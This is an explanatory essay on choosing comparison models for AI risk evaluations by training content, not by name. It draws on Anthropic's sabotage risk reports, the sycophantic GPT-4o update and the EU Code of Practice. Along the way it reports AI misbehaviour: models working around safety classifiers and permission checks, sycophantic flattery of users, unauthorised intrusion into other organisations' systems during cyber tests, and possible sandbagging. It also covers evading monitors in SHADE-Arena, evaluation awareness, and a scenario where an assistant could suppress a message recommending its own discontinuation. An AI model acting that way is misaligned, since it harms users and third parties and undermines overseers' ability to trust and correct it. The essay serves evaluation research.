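# Choosing comparison models for AI capability and risk evaluations by content rather than label

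## What comparison models are for and how names mislead

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and for harmful behavior, such as deceiving users or working around the limits they set. Thorough testing takes months of expert time, and nobody can test for everything, so evaluators rely on what they know about earlier models. Someone will argue for less testing if a new model looks much like one that has been in use for a year without serious trouble, and for more if it seems very different from earlier models.

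A comparison model is an earlier model whose results serve this purpose. A comparison set is all the comparison models behind one judgement, together with the weight each one carries. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside a sibling, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's automated tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deceiving users or going along with their harmful plans. Anthropic inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the two are the same underlying model. The next section covers the many other ways developers argue from earlier models. All of these arguments depend on choosing the right comparison model, and the obvious way to choose, by name, is less reliable than it looks.

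### What goes into a model and what comes out of a test

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to continue a given text. Training sets the weights in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces the base model, which can continue a text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant.

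Everything after that is post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. OpenAI first fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

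Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. These copies are called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and a tester may get an early one, the final one, or a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute, data and the post-training recipe are content variables, meaning recorded facts about what went into a model. A label is the name, family, version number or generation that the developer gives the model.

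Safeguards are protections against misuse. Some come from post-training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Others are added around the finished model. Classifiers, for example, are separate AI systems that detect requests about topics such as hacking and stop the main model from answering. A developer can change a classifier without changing the model's weights.

A capability is what a model can do when someone asks it to, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Anthropic measures a capability when it scores its models on finding and exploiting software flaws, and it measures propensities when it monitors what the models do in daily use inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports that this monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored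 outputs. A risk score is an evaluation result used as evidence about one particular risk. For example, the share of hacking tasks a model solves is a risk score for cyberattacks, but it is almost no evidence about deception.

### Confounding

Suppose a runner is choosing between two clubs, and one club's members finish the city marathon twenty minutes faster on average. The runner should check the members' ages before crediting the coach. If the faster club's members are mostly in their twenties and the slower club's are mostly in their fifties, age is a confounder because it differs between the groups and also affects finishing times. The gap then combines the effects of coaching and age. Matching means selecting members of the two clubs who are similar in age, or giving those members more weight. The remaining gap has little or nothing to do with age, but unrecorded differences may still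 contribute to it.

When AI models are compared, a confounder is a factor that differs between them and also affects the risk score. Suppose an evaluator expects a new model to refuse harmful requests as reliably as its predecessor because the two belong to the same family. If the developer changed the reward signals in between, one of the main causes of refusal has changed even though the family name is the same. Matching means looking for earlier models with similar content, whatever their names, because names often don't reflect content closely.

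### Two names for the same weights

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The June pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had the same arrangement, as does the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair as "the same underlying model", and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on their system card, gives the more permissive safeguards of Mythos as the only difference.

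Between June and November, Anthropic introduced six names for three models. An evaluator who treated all six as separate models in a comparison set would count much of the evidence twice.

Yet the two names in a pair can receive very different risk scores, even though they share the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June pair reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because when Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, they pass it to Opus 4.8, which writes the answer. A hacking test run on "Fable 5" therefore largely measures Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block such requests instead of passing them on, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks.

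The right comparison model depends on the risk. Opus 4.8 is a fair comparison for a stranger who types an attack request into Fable 5, as long as the classifiers hold, but Mythos 5 is better for an attacker who gets past them. The second case deserves some weight. Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards generally) in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Mythos 5 is also the natural comparison for ordinary misbehaviour in ordinary work, since more than 95% of Fable sessions never trigger the classifiers. The names reflect differences in safeguards, and an evaluator who reads them as information about the weights will be misled.

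### One name for several models

The opposite problem, in which one name covers different versions of a model, is older and probably more common. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates under that name, each with new post-training. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

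OpenAI explained that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". An evaluator who used "GPT-4o" as a comparison model for sycophancy would therefore have got different results in mid-April and on April 27, even though the model's name was the same.

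Software developers encounter the same thing when they use an API, the interface through which one company's program sends requests to another company's model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model through its API under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, though DeepSeek did publish notes on them. The paper reserves the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change that materially affects a system's behavior. It also distinguishes a family identifier, such as "GPT-5", from a snapshot identifier, which denotes a single fixed version. An evaluator needs the snapshot identifier to know which model a result belongs to.

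In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to detect when a model changes behind a fixed name. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a short fixed prompt to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it), asked for a single token in reply, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its likeliest next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test looks for a shift in their averages that is too large to be explained by that variation. In trials on models they had altered themselves, it could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. Among the live services, it flagged 9 likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or new serving software, so some of these changes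 will have left the model itself unchanged. It also works only where the provider returns the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services.

Published risk scores inherit the problem. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the document does not connect the two. Anthropic came closest, by stating for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had evaluated the final released snapshot. Even there, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest that any of several internal snapshots reached, including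 versions with the safeguards removed. A maximum is a sensible figure for someone worried about the worst case. As a risk score for a comparison model it is awkward, because the figures under one name may come from different sets of weights. (One person did the scoring for this survey, though a co-author then audited the evidence.)

A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had revised the system card to describe a new version of the safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop rival models. The announcements listed on the *Claude Fable 5.2* page show that Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards as well.

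### A higher number and less compute

A higher version number does not necessarily mean that a model took more training compute. For years it roughly did at OpenAI, where each whole-number generation of GPT took around 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone to continue that pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

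The reason is post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training compute to teach models to reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model, and the result beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding.

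OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an outside estimate, though a confident one about the direction. It covers only the final training run. With experiments included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend, so an evaluator could not simply treat the exception as a new rule.

Looking up compute instead of relying on the number in a model's name would also have misled evaluators here, because the model with less compute was in many ways more capable. The mismatch between compute and capability is even clearer with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions,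 compared with 48% for GPT-4o, partly because o1 spends longer on each answer. A model's content therefore has to include the kind of training it had as well as the amount. The section on recording compute, data and post-training covers how to count that training.

GPT-4.5's version number matches its place in the order of ability, and this may not be luck. Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at a model to be called GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the number after seeing how well the model performed, and the label reflects measured performance more than inputs.

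### The question

An evaluator can therefore choose comparison models by content, label or measured behaviour. Content comes closest to the causes of a model's behaviour, but developers keep much of it private, and if the record omits the one change that matters, such as a new reward signal, two models will look more alike than they are. Labels are public and take no effort to use. They often reflect real similarities, since models in one family tend to come from the same people using much the same methods. To choose by measured behaviour, the evaluator runs some quick tests on the new model and looks for earlier models with similar results. This requires no knowledge of the training, but it can only find similarities in what the tests measure. The sycophantic GPT-4o generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI relied on for the launch decision tracked sycophancy.

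Which earlier models' risk scores, and with what weights, best predict the score a new model would get in a full evaluation of one particular risk? Does an evaluator find those earlier models more reliably by content, by label or by measured behaviour?

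## How developers and regulators now judge that a new model is like an old one

In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of the changes that would stop its safety case for one model from covering the next. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies, published in July 2025, has an appendix on when a company may treat a new model as no riskier than an older one. Both tests use a model's content and measured behaviour rather than its name, but they combine the two so differently that a model could pass one test and fail the other.

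### From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4

Anthropic's list belongs to a long document about Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the document as practice for a kind of safety case that company policy will require once models pass a capability threshold. They knew of no such document from any other frontier developer. In the document, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. One of the four reasons for Anthropic's conclusion is that Opus 4 is similar to earlier models that the company knew better.

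An appendix sets out this argument, which Anthropic calls continuity. If each generation of models follows a similar design and a similar scale of training, then evidence about one generation says something about the next. The comparison model is Claude Sonnet 3.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4. (An evaluator going by family name would have looked for an earlier Opus.)

Anthropic drew three conclusions from this comparison. First, Sonnet 3.7 was poor at scheming subtly when testers tried to get it to scheme, so if Opus 4 is not a large jump in capability, it is very unlikely to scheme well enough to get past every safeguard without testers ever catching it. Second, earlier models had behaved much the same in tests, internal use and public use, and the problems users ran into had generally turned up before release. Since Anthropic trained Opus 4 in a similar way, its test results should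 be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. Third, tests suggested that Sonnet 3.7 did not hide steps of its reasoning in text that people cannot follow. Opus 4's written reasoning had similar content and came from similar training, and the model did only somewhat better on reasoning benchmarks, so Anthropic thought it unlikely to hide much reasoning either.

This argument holds only if Sonnet 3.7 behaved as well as it seemed to and Opus 4 is similar enough to it. To show that Sonnet 3.7 behaved well, Anthropic pointed to its very wide use and to the several person-years that researchers inside and outside the company had spent looking for misaligned goals in it. To show that the models were similar, Anthropic relied partly on an estimate of how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown between them.

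### What would end the coverage

Anthropic wanted the same safety case to cover similar later models, so it listed thirteen claims that the case depends on, each with examples of what would undermine it. Six concern security, oversight and who uses the model, and the other seven concern the model itself or the tests on it.

| Claim | What would undermine it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely deployed model for misalignment | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use | Content triggers a new audit, and measured behaviour decides the result |
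| Anthropic knows of no coherent misaligned goals that would add substantially to the risk | A new audit produces concerning findings | Measured behaviour |
| The audit can find dangerous goals in models up to the level of Opus 4 | Researchers build a misaligned model that gets past the whole audit, or an audited model does something egregious | Measured behaviour, partly of other models |
| The capability tests can detect skill at deception | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests | Measured behaviour |
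| The model has no new capabilities that would defeat the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress, or a new mechanism moves far more reasoning out of readable text | Measured behaviour for the improvement, mostly content for the mechanism |
| The model is not dramatically less capable than its training would suggest | Risky skills peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly decline for no clear reason | Measured behaviour, set against a forecast from content |
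| Progress is gradual | Fine-tuning uses at least 5 times the reinforcement-learning episodes, or pretraining brings gains equal to 5 times the compute | Content |

Anthropic expected almost any new model to trigger a new audit, because even a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. It made an exception for a small "patch" to a model it had already evaluated, if the patch used less than 5% of that model's fine-tuning compute and Anthropic did not expect it to change the model's alignment. Anyone with the training records could check the compute share, but the expectation about alignment is harder to check, and OpenAI got a similar one wrong with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

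The new audit need not be a full one. Anthropic suggested that four of the original assessments might be enough for a model fine-tuned from the same base as Opus 4, by similar methods and at a similar scale. One of them is SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The new model's results must still be no more worrying than those of Opus 4. This seems sensible, because similar content can help an evaluator choose which tests to run but shouldn't replace testing.

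The two fivefold limits are the nearest thing in the document to a matching rule, but they measure different things. The pretraining limit is in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware. The reinforcement-learning limit is a count of episodes (an episode is one attempt by the model at a training task), so a developer could replace the reward signal without changing the count. The baseline also moves, because each new model is compared with the last covered model to see real use, so three successive increases of just under fivefold can add up to more than a hundredfold.

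Three months of progress is a limit on measured behaviour, although it sounds like a limit on time. Anthropic named no benchmark for it.

I think the claim about unexpectedly low capability is the most interesting of the seven for anyone hoping to predict risk scores from content.

Evaluators can forecast what a model should be able to do from its scale, training method and earlier performance. Without that forecast, a low score would look reassuring. If the model falls far short of the forecast, fine-tuning may have failed, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

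### Why Opus 4.1 passed and Sonnet 4.5 did not

Anthropic checked all thirteen claims for Claude Opus 4.1, which it had released before finishing the document, and decided that the safety case covered the model. A light audit found no major new reason for concern, and the SHADE-Arena results were no more worrying than those of Opus 4. Anthropic thought a light audit was enough because it expected largely similar behaviour, given how it had built Opus 4.1. The model was moderately better overall at working as an agent, and its written reasoning worked in much the same way as before. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.1 was about as capable as it had expected from the model's training, but admitted that it had no very precise forecasts. This is a weak check because many results would have fit such imprecise forecasts.

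Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also came out before the document was finished, but Anthropic decided the safety case did not straightforwardly cover them. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models more often recognised that they were being tested (evaluation awareness), which makes good behaviour in an audit less informative. Anthropic thought covering them would take at least minor revisions.

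Two models were excluded because of their measured behaviour, while Opus 4.1 was included in large part because of its content. Sorting by family name would have given the same three results, since only Opus 4.1 shares a family with Opus 4. But that rule would also have excluded Sonnet 3.7, the comparison model on which the whole continuity argument depends. None of Anthropic's examples of changes that would undermine the argument mentions evaluation awareness by name. Someone had to notice it and see that it mattered, which is a reason not to treat any such list as complete.

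### What outsiders could not check

The public version omits the estimated growth in effective compute between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ, so readers cannot tell how close either step came to the fivefold limits. Anthropic was much more open about the measured half of the case and published many of the test results.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw the unredacted text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that disclosure could help competitors and judged the redactions reasonable. It said these comparisons between models were the only redacted material that affected its assessment. METR agreed that the safety case covered Opus 4.1, partly because of what it had seen in private. It also agreed that sabotage risk would be low for other models within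 the stated limits. When METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute, Anthropic explained some of the method, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

Another of METR's questions turned up a mistake in the record of the training. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the document. Even with access to all the records, the developer had been wrong about a content variable, or at least too confident about it.

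METR also complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much of its case rested on continuity with earlier models and how much on test results. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might carry out simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing any of it down, and that the tests might not reveal this. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models, which is itself an argument from continuity, and partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. Earlier models are most useful as evidence where tests of the new model are weakest, so mistakes in that evidence are hard to catch.

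### The argument loses weight

Anthropic kept using the argument in 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 begins its evidence with experience of prior models, and its February *Risk Report* (2026) again rated sabotage risk very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report and saw five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found inadequate support for another of the February report's conclusions, that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of automating research and development.

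Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview. The gap in capability between this model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases, so Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight than before. It still considered the two models similar enough, in the aspects of development that matter most for alignment, for experience with one to be some evidence about the other. Similarity in content therefore partly offset the difference in measured behaviour. The public cannot assess this judgement because Anthropic redacted some of the supporting material.

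The April update also explains why a clean record counts as evidence. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 and earlier models lacked the skill to hide coherent misaligned goals during heavy use, so any such goals should have produced warning signs. The same clean record is weaker evidence for a model that is better at concealment.

Anthropic was also more cautious about passing its conclusions on to the next model. The 2025 document had numerical limits, but Anthropic now wrote that its assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", because alignment is so sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. It said it would probably redo the analysis for any training run that could change the result. It added that a much more capable model with the same observed tendencies would probably be riskier, which means that a close match on propensity is not enough if capability has changed.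 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview, for example, to be both its best-aligned model and riskier than any earlier one.

The comparison is simpler for a model behind the frontier. In May, Anthropic concluded from measured behaviour that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

By August, comparing models by measured behaviour had also become difficult. Anthropic's next Risk Report covered an unreleased model called Model 2, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), includes two measurements that imply different amounts of progress. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which Mowshowitz takes to be about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A limit of three months' progress could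 therefore class the models as similar or different, depending on the test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability. Two models that both score near the top of a test will look similar on it even if their capabilities differ widely.

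The August report also raised the misalignment risk rating from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that the change reflected uncertainty.

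Some of those disclosures were about Anthropic's own models. On 30 July it had described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have been able to reach the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found among them a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

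That last incident matters for the continuity argument because Opus 4.6 was the comparison model for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic wrote in April that its earlier models had shown no warning signs of coherent dangerous goals, the incident was three months old and nobody at the company had identified it. The incident does not prove the April claim wrong, because the model was taking a hacking test at the time, and breaking into the wrong system during such a test is very different from pursuing a hidden goal. But the continuity argument assumes that people would notice if something went wrong, and here they took about seven months. Mowshowitz makes much the same objection to Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring. He also thought the August argument against misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts was rather weak, since it rested mostly on experience, though he thought its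 conclusion was probably true.

The two problems weakened different parts of the argument. Mythos Preview resembled its predecessor less than earlier models had resembled theirs, and an evaluator can respond to that by choosing or weighting comparison models better. The missed incidents meant that the record of the earlier models was incomplete, which better matching cannot fix.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

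The EU's test determines how much outside scrutiny a model receives. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the test in Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing is not conclusive proof. The test is applied separately to each "systemic risk", of which the Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model might therefore have an acceptable comparison for cyberattacks but none for manipulation.

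The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". It qualifies if it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report has gone to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, or if it went on the market before the chapter's publication. The second criterion uses a release date, which works much like a label, rather than content or measured behaviour. The sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o meets it. Excluding that version as a reference for manipulation would require invoking a further condition, that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

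The company must also have "sufficient visibility" into the older model's characteristics, a requirement that covers both content and measured behaviour. The Code presumes that a company has this visibility into any model it developed itself. For another company's model, the Code presumes it only if the company has access to everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Most companies will therefore compare their new models with their own old ones, even if a rival's model would be a closer match.

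The new model then has to meet three conditions to count as "similarly safe or safer":

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. This is a judgement about use, and it draws on both content and measured behaviour.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. This rests on measured behaviour.
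- The company knows of no difference in the models' characteristics that it could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one. This rests on content and measured behaviour together.

The benchmark condition limits only how far a new model can score above the old one. Anthropic's 2025 limits allowed a somewhat better model, up to three months' progress in reasoning, whereas the Code allows only minor increases. Opus 4.1 made a moderate gain in agentic skill, which was within Anthropic's limits but might well have exceeded the Code's. A company's new flagship will rarely qualify for the exemption, which looks more useful for smaller and cheaper models.

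Anthropic treated a surprisingly low score as a possible sign of sandbagging, whereas under the Code such a score helps a model pass. The Code does require the company to use testing methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. But it has no equivalent of Anthropic's forecast from scale and training method, so a misleadingly low score is easier to miss.

The characteristics that the Code names do not include training compute or training data. Its list runs "such as relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, affordances, and safety mitigations" (affordances are things like the tools and access a model has). "Such as" leaves the list open, and the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, so a regulator could reasonably ask about a large change in training data. But a company could also compare every item on the list without mentioning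 training. Elsewhere, Measure 1.2 gives training compute as one possible trigger for extra evaluations, and Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe each model's training method and data, and how they differ from those of its other models on the market. Measure 7.3 requires the company to justify any use of the exemption in the same report. The AI Office will therefore have at least a high-level description of the model's training method and data alongside the claim of similarity, and can compare the two.

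The condition on differences covers only known differences. A company that has kept poor records, or knows little about the reference model, will know of fewer differences. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for missing information and measurement error, but it gives no figure.

If a model qualifies, the company is exempt from two duties. Before release, it need not have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk. After release, it need not give such evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption saves time, since the Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. But a reference model that qualified because of its release date may never have had an external evaluation either. The company could then release a new model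 based on its own comparison, without an independent test of either model. Such a comparison can be wrong, as METR's question about the chain of thought illustrates.

If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete whatever it skipped. If a company had used Opus 4.6 as a reference for cyberattacks, the discovery in August 2026 of an incident from January might have started that six-month period. The newer model could then have stayed on sale without the skipped assessment until more than a year after the incident.

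## Deciding what the comparison must answer

Suppose OpenAI wanted to compare its withdrawn, sycophantic GPT-4o update with other models. To guess how sycophantic the next update would be, it would look at earlier updates made in much the same way. To find out whether the thumbs-up reward signal caused the sycophancy, it would need a version of the same update trained without that signal. To judge how much harm the update could add, it would look at the other chatbots its users could have used instead, however they were made.

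Questions about prediction, cause and added risk each need their own comparison set. A set that suits one question can lead to a badly wrong answer to another. This mistake is easy to miss because an evaluator who matched the models on some characteristic will seem to have been careful.

### Prediction, cause and added risk

In prediction, the evaluator wants to know what risk score the new model would get in a full evaluation. Anything known beforehand may help, whether or not it causes the score, just as a falling barometer helps to predict rain without causing it. The evaluator can therefore use quick benchmark results and facts about training, if they predict well. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that where no risk estimate exists yet, evaluators could choose their tests by early signs such as the training data, the development techniques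 and the scale of release.

A causal question concerns the effect of one change in training. *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes predictive comparisons between cases with different inputs from causal inference, which concerns what would happen to an outcome as a result of an intervention. For example, the effect of a new reward signal on sycophancy is the difference in sycophancy between the model trained with the signal and an otherwise identical model trained without it, and usually only one of those models exists.

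*Design of Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 2010) illustrates this common statistical problem with a job-training programme. Each man has two possible levels of later earnings, one with the programme and one without, and nobody ever observes both. Rosenbaum repeats the statistician William Cochran's advice to ask how one would run the study as a controlled experiment. An AI developer can sometimes run that experiment by post-training the same checkpoint twice with a single difference. Outsiders have to look for released models that approximate such a pair.

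Added risk, usually called marginal risk in the literature, is the risk with the new model minus the risk at some baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models as the baseline. The choice can decide the result. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open model did about as well as human experts on three tests, covering virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, but worse than the best open models. The model may therefore seem alarming when compared with experts, but it will seem to add little when compared with what anyone can already download.

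Evaluators of biological and cyber risks typically compare a model with what people can find by searching the internet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that other available models might be a better baseline for judging a particular release, but warns that this baseline rises as companies release more models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that even "current AI systems" is an ambiguous baseline, because it may or may not include the company's own systems. It also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

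Similar content matters much less for this question than for questions about prediction or cause. If a criminal could use a rival's model instead, that model belongs in the comparison set even if its training was completely different.

### From training to a risk score

Training compute, data and the post-training recipe produce a model's capabilities and propensities. The model's behaviour in a test depends on those capabilities and propensities, its safeguards, and test conditions such as the instructions, tools and time allowed. The risk score summarises part of that behaviour.

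Capability and propensity are hard to separate in the score. A model that is good at finding ways around a permission check has more opportunities to misbehave than one that never finds any, so it may take harmful actions more often even if it is no more inclined to use any given opportunity.

Test conditions can matter as much as anything in training. Two models may match perfectly on content and still get very different scores because their evaluators wrote different instructions. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a choice between safe and harmful tools. When the harmful tools had innocent-sounding names, OpenAI's o4-mini chose them 59.3% of the time, up from 15.8%, although the tools did the same things and carried the same warnings. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated settings and collected more than 600,000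 samples from 23 models. In one setting, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's wishes, and telling it not to act in ways that people would disapprove of.

A model's name can be a result of this chain, as GPT-4.5's version number may have been, but it does not cause anything in it. This matters when matching models for comparison.

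### How matching can hide an effect

In a hypothetical case, a developer post-trains each of ten base models twice, once with an old recipe and once with a new one. It sorts the twenty resulting models by capability and records how often each takes a harmful action, such as deleting someone's files to get past an error. The rate depends only on capability, because more capable models find more of these shortcuts.

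| Capability of finished model | Tasks with a harmful action | Old-recipe models | New-recipe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 6 | 1 |
| Middle | 3% | 3 | 3 |
| High | 9% | 1 | 6 |
| Average rate for the ten models | | 2.4% | 6.4% |

The new recipe raises the average rate from 2.4% to 6.4%. Both groups started from the same ten base models, so the recipe caused the rise.

Suppose an evaluator tries to be fair by comparing each new-recipe model only with old-recipe models of equal capability. Under both recipes, the rate is 9% for high-capability models, 3% for medium-capability models and 1% for low-capability models. The difference is zero at every level, so the new recipe looks harmless even though it raises the overall rate by making models more capable. Matching on capability removes that effect from the comparison.

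Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this overcontrol bias. Capability is a mediator here because it lies on the causal path from the recipe to the harmful actions. Holding capability fixed blocks the part of the recipe's effect that passes through it. Cinelli and colleagues also show that matching on a consequence of a mediator introduces some of the same bias. A model's price, leaderboard rank and sometimes version number partly reflect its capability, so an evaluator who compares only models "of the same generation" may be matching on capability unintentionally.

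Matching on capability gave the wrong answer about the recipe, but it is the right comparison for predicting a new model's result. If the developer makes an eleventh model with the new recipe and quick tests show that its capability is high, the evaluator gets the best forecast, 9%, by matching on capability.

Models' attitudes to risk, in the gambler's sense, may involve a real mediator of this kind. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that the leading models of 2026 tend to behave more stably and consistently than older ones. They attribute this to the newer models' greater use of expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. An evaluator who compared only models that use expected value might find little difference between the generations, even though the difference is real.

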